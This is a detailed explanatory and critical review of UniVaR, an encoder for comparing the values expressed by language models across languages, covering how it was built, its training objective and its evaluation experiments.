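# UniVaR: comparing the values of language models across languages

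## What UniVaR is and why it was made

UniVaR (Universal Value Representation) is a text encoder, a program that turns text into a list of numbers. It encodes a language model's answers to questions about values. Researchers can then compare models, or one model in several languages, by measuring the distance between the encoded answers.

In one example from *High-Dimension Human Value Representation in Large Language Models* (2025), Cahyawijaya, Chen and colleagues asked ChatGPT, in English and in Chinese, whether to get vaccinated with an experimental product or hold off for now. In English, ChatGPT declined to give personal medical advice and referred the user to a health professional. In Chinese, it called vaccination very important and recommended that anyone eligible get vaccinated as soon as possible, consulting a doctor if in doubt. UniVaR turns each question and answer, after translation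 into English, into a vector (a list of numbers), and ChatGPT's English vectors lie comparatively far from its Chinese ones. The researchers interpret the contrast as freedom of choice against social responsibility, but the English answer never mentions freedom and could just as well reflect a trained habit of avoiding medical advice.

Eight researchers at the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology (HKUST) built UniVaR, with Pascale Fung as senior author. Fung directed the university's Centre for Artificial Intelligence Research from 2018 to 2024. She is now a chair professor at HKUST and chief research and innovation officer of AMI Labs, which she co-founded.

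Cahyawijaya, Chen and colleagues (2024) posted the first version of the paper in April 2024. They trained the encoder on the output of eight models and tested it on four others: LLaMA2, ChatGPT, the Arabic-English model JAIS and the Chinese-English model Yi. The version they presented in 2025 at NAACL, a large conference on computational linguistics, covers 15 models and 25 languages. They trained on the output of eight models and used the other seven only for testing: the original four plus Llama 3, Command-R and Maral, a Persian-English model. Few of the models handle all the languages, so there are 127 combinations of model and language. The paper calls each combination a value ID and treats it as a separate set of values, so ChatGPT in English and ChatGPT in Chinese have different value IDs. All 15 models date from 2024 or earlier, so the findings describe an old generation of models.

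UniVaR was made because nobody had a clear view of what values training had put into language models. Cahyawijaya and colleagues wrote that even a model's producers lack this overview when they release it. Developers tune models on the judgements of crowd workers, who disagree with one another, and they put more of this work into some languages than others. Cahyawijaya and colleagues note that English-language models from North American institutions tend towards the liberal values of the American coasts, while models from Chinese institutions may add Chinese values. In the first version of their paper, they asked whether different models show consistent values within one language, whether one model's values differ between languages, and whether values can pass from one model to another.

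### What counts as a value

The paper's idea of human values is very broad. It includes general ethical principles, such as those of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, and the teachings of particular traditions (Enlightenment, Confucian, Hindu or Islamic). It also includes laws, such as Thailand's lèse-majesté law and the European Union's data protection regulation, the etiquette and good practice of societies and professions, and what people want from an assistant in a given job, such as empathy in health care or helpfulness in customer service.

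Social scientists usually use "value" more narrowly, to mean a general, fairly stable aim that guides a person's choices. A data protection law is not a value in that sense, though it may rest on several. The broader meaning also covers more than the encoder's training questions, which the authors generated from 87 reference values, such as individualism versus collectivism. They compiled these values largely from existing value surveys. Lèse-majesté and call centre manners presumably come up only where a question about tradition or work happens to touch on them.

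One of the three survey traditions that matter most here comes from the psychologist Shalom Schwartz. He proposed that people in all cultures recognise the same basic values but rank them differently. His original theory has ten values: self-direction, stimulation, hedonism, achievement, power, security, conformity, tradition, benevolence and universalism (listed in *VISPA*, Zheng, Zhong and colleagues, 2026). A later refinement divides them into 19. In one of Schwartz's questionnaires, respondents read short portraits of people and rate how similar each person is to themselves.

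Geert Hofstede scored national cultures on six dimensions. Power distance is the degree to which people accept that power is unequal, and uncertainty avoidance is their discomfort with the unpredictable. The others are individualism, masculinity, long-term orientation and indulgence. The World Values Survey has polled national samples since 1981 on topics including religion, family, politics and work. The political scientists Ronald Inglehart and Christian Welzel used its results to make a well-known map of countries with two axes, one from traditional to secular-rational values and the other from survival to self-expression values.

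### Embeddings

An embedding is a list of numbers that represents a text, chosen so that texts alike in some particular respect lie close together. The numbers work like coordinates on a map, except that there are several hundred of them instead of two. A space with that many dimensions can't be drawn, but distances in it are calculated the same way.

Suppose an encoder produced only two numbers per text, and returned (0.9, 0.1) for one answer, (0.8, 0.3) for a second and (0.1, 0.9) for a third. The straight-line distance between the first and second is √(0.1² + 0.2²), or about 0.22, and between the first and third it is √(0.8² + 0.8²), or about 1.13. The first answer is therefore much closer to the second than to the third. To compare groups of answers, a researcher can average the vectors in each group and measure the distance between the averages, as the UniVaR paper does in an appendix.

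Training determines what it means for two texts to be close. An ordinary sentence encoder learns to put texts with similar meanings together. It would probably place the two vaccination answers side by side, since both are about vaccines and doctors, and put an answer about lending money to a friend somewhere else. Comparing values requires a different kind of similarity, so UniVaR's encoder was trained to place answers together when they come from the same model in the same language, whatever the subject. Its developers translated everything into English first, to leave as few clues as possible about the original language. The project page, *High dimension representation of human values in LLMs* (2025), includes the heading "It is not a Sentence Embedding" to mark the difference.

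Answers from one model in one language share many things besides values, such as style, favourite phrases and traces of translation. UniVaR relies on the assumption that training removes these and keeps the values, and it measures values only to the extent that this is true.

### The case against few dimensions

Cahyawijaya and colleagues argue that six, ten or 19 dimensions are too few to give a full picture of the values in a language model. They count six for Hofstede, ten for the World Values Survey and 19 for Schwartz. In the first version of the paper, they compared a survey to sampling from everything a model might express, and called it limited because it reaches only a few dimensions. They wanted a representation with many more.

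This is partly right. Two models could have identical scores on all six of Hofstede's dimensions and still disagree about euthanasia or the treatment of animals. A longer list of numbers could record disagreements that the six scores miss. Free text also helps, perhaps more than the extra numbers, because answers in sentences contain reasons, conditions and hedges that are lost when a respondent ticks a box on a scale.

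But the comparison is not quite fair, because six and 19 are the sizes of summaries that researchers distilled from a larger number of questions, and anyone who wants more detail can go back to those questions. A model's answers to every item in the World Values Survey would also make a vector with hundreds of coordinates, each with a plain label. The length of an embedding is a design choice that limits how much the embedding can hold, and finding out how many independent differences between models it does hold takes measurement. The encoder also learned from questions about 87 values, most of them derived from surveys, so it has had little chance to learn about values that the surveys missed.

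The larger drawback is that the coordinates have no names. A reader who learns that a country scores high on power distance knows roughly what to expect of its schools and offices, but nobody can tell what two models disagree about from a difference in the 200th coordinate of an embedding. UniVaR's distances measure only how much two sets of answers differ. To find out how they differ, the authors read the answers and described the contrasts in words close to those of the surveys: individualism versus collectivism, and emotional security versus benevolence.

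Names are also useful for changing a model. Zheng and colleagues assembled 31 named values, including Schwartz's ten and Hofstede's six, and looked for a direction inside the model that corresponds to each. By pushing the model's internal activity along the direction for benevolence, they can get an answer that gives benevolence more weight. UniVaR doesn't provide named directions like these. Giving up names for capacity seems reasonable if the goal is to find out whether two models differ at all across a wide range of questions, but finding out how they differ will still take the surveys or a good deal of reading.

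### Pluralistic alignment

Alignment means making an AI system act in accordance with human values and preferences, which raises the question of whose values and preferences to use. Zheng and colleagues write that training on human feedback often converges on a single averaged set of preferences, and that a model aligned to an average may systematically favour some perspectives over others. Pluralistic alignment tries to design AI systems that serve people with different values. *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen and colleagues, 2024) sets out three forms of it that later papers have widely adopted.

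Under **Overton pluralism**, a model gives the whole range of reasonable answers to a question. The name comes from the Overton window, the range of positions that a public treats as acceptable. If W(x) is the set of reasonable answers to a question x, a model M is Overton-pluralistic when M(x) = W(x). A single response can qualify if it combines the whole set. Asked about the experimental vaccine, such a model would give the reasons for taking it now and for waiting. Much depends on which answers count as reasonable, and somebody has to decide that.

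**Steerable pluralism** means that the model takes on a particular perspective when asked and reflects it faithfully. For example, a user could ask for an answer to the vaccine question that puts duty to the community first. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) names cultural alignment, which means fitting a model to a particular group or culture, as a popular use of steerable pluralism, and includes personalisation in the same category.

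Distributional pluralism means that a model's answers, over many repetitions, match the spread of answers in a target population. If 70 percent of a country's adults would take a vaccine and 30 percent would wait, the model should recommend taking it about 70 percent of the time.

The three forms need different tests. Zheng and colleagues measure Overton pluralism by how many of the relevant values a response covers, and steerability by how often the response reflects the value that the user asked for. For the distributional form, they compute the Jensen-Shannon distance, a measure of how much two probability distributions differ, between the model's answers and those of real people. Every answer in UniVaR's training and test data comes from a language model rather than a person. UniVaR can therefore show that ChatGPT answers differently in Chinese and in English, but not, without further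 data, whether the Chinese answers resemble what people in China would say.

### What the authors meant it for

Cahyawijaya and colleagues write of an urgent need to understand the values in language models before deployment, and they present UniVaR as a tool for making models more transparent and accountable. In the ethics statement of the NAACL version, they describe it as a tool for inspecting value distributions to compare models, languages and cultures, and add that it is "not a benchmark on the adequacy of human value alignment in each LLM". A large distance between two models therefore doesn't mean that either is poorly aligned.

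Other passages suggest broader uses. The abstract of the first version mentioned a need to align models without costly, large-scale human annotation. The NAACL version drops this from its abstract but still names the transfer of values between models as a possible use. In an appendix, the paper also uses UniVaR distances to track a small model, Phi-2, during training towards the answers that other models give in Chinese. It calls this assessing the degree of value alignment, which seems to conflict with the ethics statement. The two are compatible if "alignment" here means only movement towards a chosen target. The distances cannot show whether that target is a good one.

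Pluralism is not one of UniVaR's stated aims. In the body of the NAACL version, Cahyawijaya and colleagues use the word "pluralistic" only to describe ValuePrism, a dataset of human values, rights and duties that they use for testing. They use the word the same way in a revised preprint, and their project page does not mention pluralism. They come closest on their conference poster, where they call UniVaR a "cultural value embedding".

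UniVaR's link to pluralistic alignment comes from later work by others. *VALUEFLOW* (2026), a paper on pluralistic and steerable alignment, cites UniVaR. *CALM* (2026), a paper on culturally self-aware language models, includes results on UniVaR's main test, value identification, in which a classifier tries to identify the model and language an answer came from using an embedding alone.

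## How to build the embedding

UniVaR's training data start as a list of 87 values and grow into about a million question-and-answer pairs in English, each labelled with its value ID. An encoder then learns to recognise the labels. The steps are simple enough to repeat with newer models, but several of them let in information that has little to do with values. One of the paper's examples illustrates most of the procedure: would you rather work overtime to finish a project, or delegate to protect your work-life balance?

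### Writing the questions

In the main text, Cahyawijaya and colleagues list the sources of the 87 values as the World Values Survey, Hofstede's dimensions, Schwartz's theory in its original and refined forms, and a survey by the psychologist Milton Rokeach. The list in an appendix omits the refined theory and adds AllSides Media Bias, which rates American news outlets from left to right. Neither list includes GLOBE, a study of culture and leadership in 62 societies, but the overtime question comes from the contrast between "performance orientation" and "humane orientation", GLOBE's names for two of its dimensions. This overlap matters because the researchers later test the encoder on GLOBE questions and describe GLOBE's values as fairly distinct from those in training. They don't print the 87 values, so the extent of the overlap is unclear.

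GPT-4 wrote 50 scenarios for each of 87 values. The prompt specified short, natural questions that would bring out personal and regional differences without naming a region or country. Mixtral 8x7B, an open model from the French company Mistral, then turned each scenario into a question about whether the speaker should do the thing described. Of the resulting 4,350 questions, 4,296 passed a manual check. Mixtral also wrote four paraphrases of each question so that a model's result wouldn't depend on one wording, which brought the total to 21,480.

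The questions are supposed to be value-eliciting. In the first version of the paper, Cahyawijaya and colleagues defined this to mean that any two models with different values must give different answers. No real question can meet that definition, since two models that disagree only about euthanasia may well give the same answer to a question about overtime. The NAACL version requires only that the answer depend on the model's values, so a trolley problem qualifies but an arithmetic problem doesn't.

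Some of the published examples are doubtful even by the looser standard. One is a question about whether women in "your society" are encouraged to pursue interests outside the home. A language model has no society, so when it answers in Japanese it will probably describe Japan. Such an answer mostly reflects knowledge rather than values, and if it names Japan, it also reveals the label that the encoder has to learn. The researchers don't describe a step for removing place names. Anyone repeating the procedure should add one, and should probably filter the questions more strictly.

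### Collecting and translating the answers

The researchers translated the questions with the 3.3-billion-parameter version of NLLB-200, a translation model from Meta. Each language model answered in the languages it supports, and NLLB-200 then translated all the non-English question-answer pairs back into English to hide the original language.

In the paper's illustration, LLaMA2's English answer to the overtime question favors delegating. ChatGLM's Chinese answer and JAIS's Arabic answer both favor working overtime, on the grounds that the task is part of the job's responsibility. But only one of the three English versions on the right of the diagram favors overtime, so the diagram reverses either the Chinese or the Arabic answer. This is probably a drawing mistake, but a real mistranslation of this kind would be very hard to spot among a million pairs, and the paper reports no check of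 the translations by bilingual readers.

The UniVaR paper gives NLLB-200's published scores on chrF++, a 0-to-100 measure of how closely a translation overlaps with a reference. For translation into English, the scores are 71.3 from Portuguese, 56.2 from Chinese, 55.1 from Japanese and 33.9 from Quechua. An encoder may therefore be able to identify answers translated from Quechua by their garbled English, regardless of the values they express.

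As the paper describes it, the questions are translated back into English along with the answers, so a Chinese pair contains a question that has gone from English to Chinese and back, while an English pair contains the original wording. The question alone may then carry traces of the pair's language. Pairing the translated answer with the original English question would easily avoid this. The answers would still contain translationese, which the researchers test for separately.

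The eight training models cover very different numbers of languages:

| Training model | Languages |
|---|---|
| Aya 101 | 12 |
| BLOOMZ RLHF | 8 |
| Mixtral Instruct | 5 |
| Nous Hermes Mixtral | 5 |
| Mistral Instruct | 5 |
| SeaLLM | 4 |
| ChatGLM-3 | 2 |
| SOLAR Instruct | 1 |
| **Total value IDs** | **42** |

With one answer per question for each of the 42 value IDs, the 21,480 questions give 902,160 pairs, close to the stated million. The first version of the paper supports this reading. It lists 59 value IDs across training and test models, which would give 1.27 million pairs, and reports about 1.3 million. But Cahyawijaya and colleagues attribute the million pairs to "25 LLM values" on their poster, which would give about 540,000. They may have confused value IDs with languages.

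The seven test models add 73 value IDs, bringing the total to 115, but the paper gives 127. The table of models probably omits 12 combinations, because the paper puts the accuracy of random guessing at 0.78 percent, or about one in 127. The table also lists Turkish for Aya, although Turkish isn't among the 25 languages.

Only 11 of the 25 languages occur in the training data. The other 14, including Korean, Russian, Thai and Swahili, appear only in the answers of test models, so the encoder has to apply to them what it learned from other languages. All eight training models answered in English, but only Aya answered in Japanese, so the encoder could not learn to distinguish what is typical of Japanese answers from what is typical of Aya's. Mixtral, Mistral and a fine-tuned version of Mixtral account for 15 of the 42 value IDs.

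### What the encoder is meant to extract

Cahyawijaya and colleagues assume that two sets of factors determine a model's parameters θ. One set, v, decides which values the model expresses. The other, o, decides everything else, such as wording and syntax. They write this as θ = φ(v, o). Anyone who could invert the function φ could read v directly from the parameters, but nobody knows φ, and the makers of closed models don't publish θ. The researchers therefore look for an embedding Z of the model's answers that solves

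maximise I(v; Z) − H(Z).

H(Z) is the entropy of Z, a measure of how much it varies. I(v; Z) is the mutual information between v and Z, or how much knowing one reduces uncertainty about the other. The first term should keep information about values in the embedding, and the second should keep other information out.

Taken literally, the formula doesn't work, because an encoder that returned the same vector for every text would maximize it. Mutual information I(v; Z) equals H(Z) − H(Z | v), so the whole expression reduces to −H(Z | v), where H(Z | v) is the variation left in Z once v is known. That encoder's output would have no variation, so the expression would reach its maximum, zero. Tsai, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Self-supervised Learning from a Multi-view Perspective*, avoid this by first requiring I(v; Z) to be as large as possible, and only then looking for the embedding with the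 least leftover variation. The flaw is harmless in practice because UniVaR's training never computes the formula.

The encoder can't be trained directly on a model's values, v, because they are unobservable, so training uses pairs of views instead. A view is a small set of QA pairs from one value ID. For example, one view might contain ChatGLM's Chinese answer about overtime, and another its Chinese answer about honesty. The encoder turns the views X₁ and X₂ into embeddings Z₁ and Z₂, and training maximises I(Z₁; Z₂), the information that they share. The two views cover different subjects, so whatever they have in common should come from the model. The first version of the paper gives the example of a model that answers two trolley problems. Its leaning towards utilitarianism would appear in both answers, so the embeddings would retain it, but they would discard the phrasing, which would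 differ between the answers.

This reasoning needs the **multi-view assumption**, which says that for some small number ε

I(v; X₂ | X₁) ≤ ε and I(v; X₁ | X₂) ≤ ε.

In words, someone who has seen one view learns almost nothing more about the model's values from the other. In the first version, Cahyawijaya and colleagues compare the views to two photographs of the same face, for which this is plausible. It is much less plausible for answers about overtime and euthanasia, which reveal different things about the model's values. The authors tried to deal with this by drawing views from a "sufficient" set of QA pairs, one so complete that no further pair would add any information about v. But each view held at most five pairs, which can hardly cover 87 values.

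Tsai and colleagues proved that an embedding learned this way can lose up to ε of the relevant information, so the guarantee is lost when ε is large. In their review *To Compress or Not to Compress* (2023), Ravid Shwartz-Ziv and Yann LeCun warn that the views may not share all the relevant information, in which case discarding what they don't share can hurt performance. UniVaR would probably lose values that come up in only a few questions. For example, it could lose a model's view on euthanasia but would keep a habit of appealing to duty, because that habit shows up in almost all the model's answers.

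### What else the views share

Two views from one value ID may share information beyond values. This excess is written I(X₁; X₂ | v), the information they still have in common once v is known. Tsai and colleagues also prove that even the most compressed embedding that keeps everything the views share must keep this excess. Cahyawijaya and colleagues acknowledge this and say they translated and paraphrased the pairs to keep the excess small. According to their appendix, however, Mixtral paraphrased only the questions. The answers kept their style, except where translation changed it, and the English answers were used unchanged. If a model tends to use numbered lists and end by recommending a professional, it will do so on many subjects, so its phrasing in two answers isn't independent in the way the trolley example requires.

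The notation makes this problem look smaller than it is. The researchers assume that each value ID has its own distinct v, so knowing v is the same as knowing the value ID. If the questions in the two views are also drawn independently, the views share no further information once v is known, and I(X₁; X₂ | v) is zero however much the encoder relies on style. An encoder that recognised every value ID by its punctuation would still achieve the highest possible I(v; Z). Style and values never vary separately in the training data, so no formula applied to those data alone can separate them.

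The choice of labels adds to the pressure on the embedding to encode things other than values. Mixtral and Nous Hermes Mixtral are closely related, and both answered in English. Training pushes their answers apart whether or not their values differ, and where the values are the same, the embedding can separate the answers only by style or some other quirk. The same is true when one model answers in two languages, and this problem is separate from whether a language can stand for a culture.

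Training data that better separates values from style could help. One model could be told to favour different values each time it answers the same questions, which would change the values in its answers but leave much of the style the same. Or a single model could rewrite all the answers in a uniform style before training, though it might add some of its own values. Neither would take much compute compared with generating a million answers.

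### Training

The encoder is a single network that processes both views with the same weights, an arrangement called a Siamese network. Its starting point was Nomic Embed v1, a sentence encoder with 137 million parameters, which the researchers chose because it can take in long texts. They trained it with a contrastive loss called InfoNCE. For a batch of B pairs of views, the loss is

L = −(1/B) Σᵢ log [ exp(sim(Zᵢ, Z′ᵢ)/τ) / Σⱼ exp(sim(Zᵢ, Z′ⱼ)/τ) ].

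Here Zᵢ and Z′ᵢ are the embeddings of two views from the same value ID, and sim measures their similarity. The sum over j covers the second views of all pairs in the batch, so the encoder is trained to pick out each view's true partner from among them. The temperature τ controls how much small differences in similarity count.

Suppose a batch contains three pairs, and the first view has a similarity of 0.8 to its partner and 0.3 and 0.1 to the other two candidates. Dividing by a temperature of τ = 0.5 gives 1.6, 0.6 and 0.2, whose exponentials are 4.95, 1.82 and 1.22. The partner's share of the total is 4.95/8.00, or 0.62, so the loss for this view is −log 0.62, about 0.48 using natural logarithms. Random guessing among the three candidates would give log 3, about 1.10. To reduce the loss, training moves the partner closer and the other two further away. At τ = 0.1, the same similarities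 would give a loss of only 0.008, leaving almost nothing to correct. The paper doesn't state which temperature it used.

A low loss guarantees that the embeddings share information, because I(Z₁; Z₂) is at least log B − L, where B is the batch size and L is the loss. With 64 pairs in a batch, this bound can't exceed log 64, or 4.16, which is enough to tell 42 equally common labels apart, since that takes log 42, or 3.74. But the loss has no term that pulls value IDs with similar values together. It pushes all different labels apart, and two value IDs presumably end up near each other when the encoder has trouble distinguishing their answers, which may be because the values are similar or because the prose is.

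The method uses labels, although Cahyawijaya and colleagues call it self-supervised. The labels need no annotation, since whoever asks the questions knows which model is answering and in which language. But with only 42 labels, a batch of 64 must contain repeats. If the labels are equally common, the 63 candidates treated as mismatches for each view will include an average of 1.5 with its own value ID. The formula as printed pushes these away too. In the toy batch, suppose that the second candidate has the same label as the first view and that the encoder has rightly given it a similarity of 0.8 also. The loss then rises from 0.48 to 0.81, which penalises the encoder for a correct similarity.

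One known remedy, from *Supervised Contrastive Learning* (Khosla et al., 2020), is to count every item in the batch with the same label as a match. *SINCERE* (Feeney and Hughes, 2023) showed that this only partly solves the problem. While the loss pulls one matching pair together, it still treats the other items of that class as mismatches, and the effect grows with their number. The SINCERE loss leaves those items out of the denominator, which would lower the figure in the toy batch to 0.22. In experiments with images, it separated the classes more clearly and matched or improved accuracy.

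For UniVaR the damage is probably modest, since only about one mismatch in 42 would be false. The paper doesn't explain how the training handled repeated labels, so anyone reusing the released code should check this first. The simplest precaution is to allow each value ID only once per batch, which limits the batch size to 42.

The remaining settings are ordinary. The researchers trained for one epoch (one pass through the data) with the AdamW optimiser, a learning rate of 0.00001 and 1,000 warm-up steps, on four A800 graphics processors. They trained the first version with batches of 48 on a single processor.

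They also varied the size of the views. Each view contained between one and λ QA pairs, and they trained versions with λ set to 1, 5, 20 and 80. (An appendix lists 10 instead of 20, but this is probably a slip, since the group's research centre, CAiRE, released a model called *UniVaR-lambda-20*.) Larger views should fit the multi-view assumption better, because 20 answers reveal more of a model's values than one. But researchers usually want to embed single answers, which are rare in the training data when λ is large. The default is λ = 5, which did best on most measures.

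A second possible problem with views of 80 question-answer pairs is that the encoder never saw the end of the largest ones. The configuration file of CAiRE's *UniVaR-lambda-1* limits the input to 8,192 tokens, the word fragments that a model reads. If the same limit applied in training with λ = 80, a full view had room for only about 102 tokens per pair, and several of the answers printed in the paper are longer than that.

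The default model is CAiRE's *UniVaR-lambda-5*, available for download since June 2024. It was trained only on English text, so comparing a new model in several languages requires translating the answers into English first. NLLB-200 is the safest choice for this, since another translator would leave different traces in the text and could shift the embeddings for reasons unrelated to values.

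## How to check that it measures values

There is no known correct description of a language model's values to compare UniVaR's embeddings against, so they cannot be checked directly. Cahyawijaya and colleagues ran four indirect checks instead. They tested whether the embeddings identify the model and language behind an answer, whether the embeddings stop doing so on questions unrelated to values, how much the embeddings reveal about the source language of translated text, and whether the embeddings move when a model learns to answer differently.

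### Value identification

In the main test, value identification, a classifier is given the embedding of one QA pair and has to pick the right value ID out of 127. Mixtral generated the questions from items in PVQ-RR (the revised version of Schwartz's portrait questionnaire), the World Values Survey, the GLOBE survey and ValuePrism. The answers went through the same translation steps as the training data.

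Cahyawijaya and colleagues used two simple classifiers and left the encoder unchanged. Nearest-neighbour classification finds the 50 labelled embeddings closest to a new embedding and picks the most common label among them. If 14 of the 50 come from ChatGPT in Chinese and no other value ID has more than nine, the prediction is ChatGPT in Chinese. This classifier has no training step, so its accuracy depends on how the encoder arranges the embeddings.

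A linear probe learns weights w_c for each value ID c. It computes the score w_c · z + b_c from the embedding z and picks the value ID with the highest score. Because the weights are learned, the probe can ignore coordinates that don't help and amplify small differences that do. The researchers also counted how often the correct value ID was among the probe's five or ten highest-scoring choices.

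| Encoder | Nearest neighbours | Linear probe | Probe, top 5 | Probe, top 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 0.78% | 0.78% | 3.9% | 7.8% |
| Nomic Embed v1 | 1.03% | 7.11% | 21.95% | 33.29% |
| LaBSE | 4.03% | 11.76% | 32.16% | 47.48% |
| UniVaR, λ = 1 | 18.68% | 17.40% | 42.91% | 57.98% |
| UniVaR, λ = 5 | 20.37% | 18.67% | 45.75% | 61.70% |
| UniVaR, λ = 20 | 19.99% | 17.76% | 44.67% | 60.39% |
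| UniVaR, λ = 80 | 18.01% | 15.98% | 41.49% | 57.18% |

LaBSE, a multilingual sentence encoder more than three times UniVaR's size, did best of the seven baselines. The default UniVaR was five times as accurate as LaBSE with nearest neighbours, but only 1.6 times as accurate with the linear probe.

The gap narrows because the subject of a text dominates distances in an ordinary sentence encoder, but the probe can learn to discount it. The nearest neighbours of an answer about vaccination are other answers about vaccination, whichever model wrote them. If each value ID answered each question once, all the other answers to the same question have the wrong label, which would explain why Nomic, UniVaR's starting point, barely beats chance. With the probe, Nomic reaches 7.11 percent. Ordinary embeddings therefore already hold a good deal of information about value IDs, and UniVaR's training partly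 made that information affect distances more. That is useful in a tool for measuring distances, but the fivefold lead overstates how much new information the encoder extracts.

View size made little difference. Accuracy peaked at λ = 5, although λ = 20 had a slightly better F1 score with nearest neighbours (17.22 against 16.84 percent). The version trained only on single pairs came within two points of the best, even though the theory calls for larger views.

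The UniVaR paper acknowledges in an appendix that the values in PVQ-RR and the World Values Survey overlap most with those in training, which could bias the combined result. The scores show no sign of this bias. The default model's nearest-neighbour accuracy was 17.53 percent on PVQ-RR and 21.10 percent on the World Values Survey, compared with 21.34 percent on GLOBE and 21.51 percent on ValuePrism, whose values the paper describes as fairly distinct from those in training. The paper concludes that UniVaR generalises to unseen values. However, an encoder that recognised models by their style would also do about equally well on all four, because style changes little with the subject.

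A different overlap seems more serious. The 127 labels include the 42 value IDs that UniVaR was trained to tell apart, while the baselines had no such training. The reported accuracy gives every label equal weight, so an encoder that recognised 60 percent of the answers from those 42 value IDs and none from the other 85 would score about 20 percent. The actual split is probably much less extreme, but the paper gives no separate accuracy for the seven models that were not used in training. Anyone repeating the test should report that figure.

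### The objection from style

Value identification, like UniVaR's training, rewards the encoder for picking up anything that reveals the value ID, including an answer's length, a stock refusal or a translation error. A high score therefore can't show that the encoder has found values.

Nobody seems to have published this criticism of UniVaR. It follows from the paper's design, and research on other encoders suggests that it matters. Sun, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models*, trained text encoders to recognise which of five chatbots had written an answer to a general prompt. Their best classifier was right 97.1 percent of the time, against 20 percent for guessing. Shuffling the words of each answer hardly lowered the accuracy, so word choice provided much of the evidence. In a separate test with four smaller open models, accuracy fell only from 96.3 to 93.0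 percent when the prompts asked for a single short paragraph, and to 91.4 percent when they asked for plain text.

Translation and paraphrasing, UniVaR's main ways of removing style, didn't remove these fingerprints either. Accuracy stayed above 90 percent after another model rephrased or translated the answers. Sun and colleagues infer that part of each fingerprint lies in the meaning of the text, which could include values. But few people would use the word "values" for the traits they describe, such as ChatGPT's detailed explanations and Claude's brevity.

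Accuracy is also an odd measure of a value encoder, because even a perfect one could not tell apart two value IDs with the same values. If values depended only on the language, a perfect value encoder would always identify the language but do no better than chance on the model, and it would score 25/127, or 19.7 percent. UniVaR's 20.37 percent is almost the same, though this is probably a coincidence. Going by the paper's list of models, the perfect encoder would have the right value ID among its top five about 74 percent of the time, whereas UniVaR does so only 45.75 percent of the time. UniVaR evidently gets the language wrong fairly often and makes up for this by identifying some models. Nobody knows how many of the value IDs really differ in their values, so we can't tell whether a score of 30 percent would be better or worse than 20.

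### Questions unrelated to values

Cahyawijaya and colleagues rightly say on their poster that a good value embedding should minimise traces of model architecture, language type and writing style. In the paper, they acknowledge that such traces might still affect UniVaR and address this concern with two control experiments.

One check uses questions from LIMA, a collection of prompts and responses for training assistants. A typical prompt asks for a Python implementation of the KMP algorithm, a text-search method. Answers to such questions should express hardly any values, so their source should not be identifiable from a pure value embedding. UniVaR's accuracy at identifying the source fell from 20.37 percent on the value questions to 2.55 percent on LIMA, and its other three versions scored between 2.55 and 2.60 percent on LIMA. The baselines scored between 2.64 and 6.58 percent, higher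 than their range on the value questions.

The LIMA result is the best evidence in the paper. The baselines' scores suggest that the LIMA answers contain clues to their origin, and UniVaR uses these clues less than ordinary encoders do. This makes it unlikely that UniVaR relies on fingerprints that appear in everything a model writes. Such fingerprints exist. When Sun and colleagues trained classifiers on answers to one collection of prompts and tested them on answers to three others, accuracy was still between 88 and 99 percent. If UniVaR had learned the same fingerprints, it would probably have kept at least some of its accuracy on LIMA.

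But UniVaR was trained only on answers to short questions about opinions and choices, and models differ in how they write such answers. Some open with a disclaimer, while others weigh both sides at length or end by recommending a professional. An encoder could identify models by these habits and then fail on Python code, where the habits don't appear. This would explain the drop in accuracy as well as the paper's own explanation does. UniVaR's remaining accuracy of 2.55 percent is also about three times chance if the test used the same 127 labels, which the paper doesn't specify.

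Two further experiments would help to decide between the explanations:

- **Matched questions.** The LIMA test could be repeated with everyday questions that have the same form as the value questions but involve hardly any values, such as whether to peel potatoes before boiling them. If UniVaR still identified the value ID, it would have to be using style.
- **A non-value encoder.** Someone could train a second encoder in exactly the same way, but on answers to non-value questions, and test it on the four value sources. If it also scored close to 20 percent, UniVaR's main result would need no values to explain it. A score near 5 percent would suggest that UniVaR had learned something specific to value questions, though this could still be the style of giving advice.

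The non-value encoder is the more important of the two, because UniVaR has so far been compared only with encoders that were never trained to recognise value IDs. Much of its lead may come from training on that task.

### Traces of translation

The other control experiment tests for translationese. The researchers took English sentences from Europarl-ST, a collection of European Parliament debates from 2008 to 2012, and tried to predict each sentence's original language from its embedding. A low score is good because it suggests that the embeddings contain little translationese.

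The paper doesn't state how many source languages it used, so the chance level has to be worked out. *Europarl-ST* (Iranzo-Sánchez, Silvestre-Cerdà and colleagues, 2019) describes the first release, which covers six languages including English. That leaves five source languages, so the right one would always have been among an encoder's top five guesses. No encoder came near that, so the researchers must have used a larger set. The Valencian research group MLLP later added Romanian, Polish and Dutch, which makes eight source languages. If these were equally common, guessing would be right 12.5 percent of the time, or 62.5 percent with five guesses.

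| | Plain text | Plain text, top 5 | Paraphrase format | Paraphrase format, top 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance (eight equal classes) | 12.5% | 62.5% | 12.5% | 62.5% |
| Seven baselines | 12.34–17.59% | 63.44–68.05% | 13.75–26.97% | 65.59–72.63% |
| UniVaR, λ = 5 | 8.43% | 58.73% | 17.12% | 63.16% |

On plain text, UniVaR scores below this estimate of chance. The estimate may be off because the classes were unequal or because untranslated English counted as a ninth, but either way UniVaR's embeddings revealed almost nothing about the source language. However, the baselines scored only slightly above chance, so the test was hard for every encoder and provides little evidence about UniVaR in particular.

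Reijnaers and Pouw (2024), in *GTNC*, used Google Translate to translate news sentences from 49 languages into English, added untranslated English as a fiftieth source, and trained a small network to identify the source language from grammatical tags alone. It was right for 15.68 percent of single sentences, against 2 percent for guessing. Using single sentences probably made the task hard, since accuracy rose steadily as more sentences were combined. UniVaR usually takes whole answers as input, which leave much more room for traces of the source language.

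The plain-text test also uses the wrong kind of translation. Human translators produced the English in Europarl, but UniVaR learned from NLLB-200's machine translations. Reijnaers and Pouw cite research showing that machine translations follow the structure of the original more closely than human translations do and carry more interference from it.

The paraphrase format is closer to UniVaR's normal input. The question is a request to paraphrase a machine-translated sentence, and the answer is the human translation of the same sentence. UniVaR's score doubles to 17.12 percent. Most baselines still score higher, with BERT the highest at 26.97 percent, but GloVe, a simple word embedding, scores 13.75 percent, lower than any version of UniVaR. The main text's statement that UniVaR captures the least translationese is therefore wrong for this format. The increase in UniVaR's score could come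 from the machine-translated text or from the question-and-answer layout.

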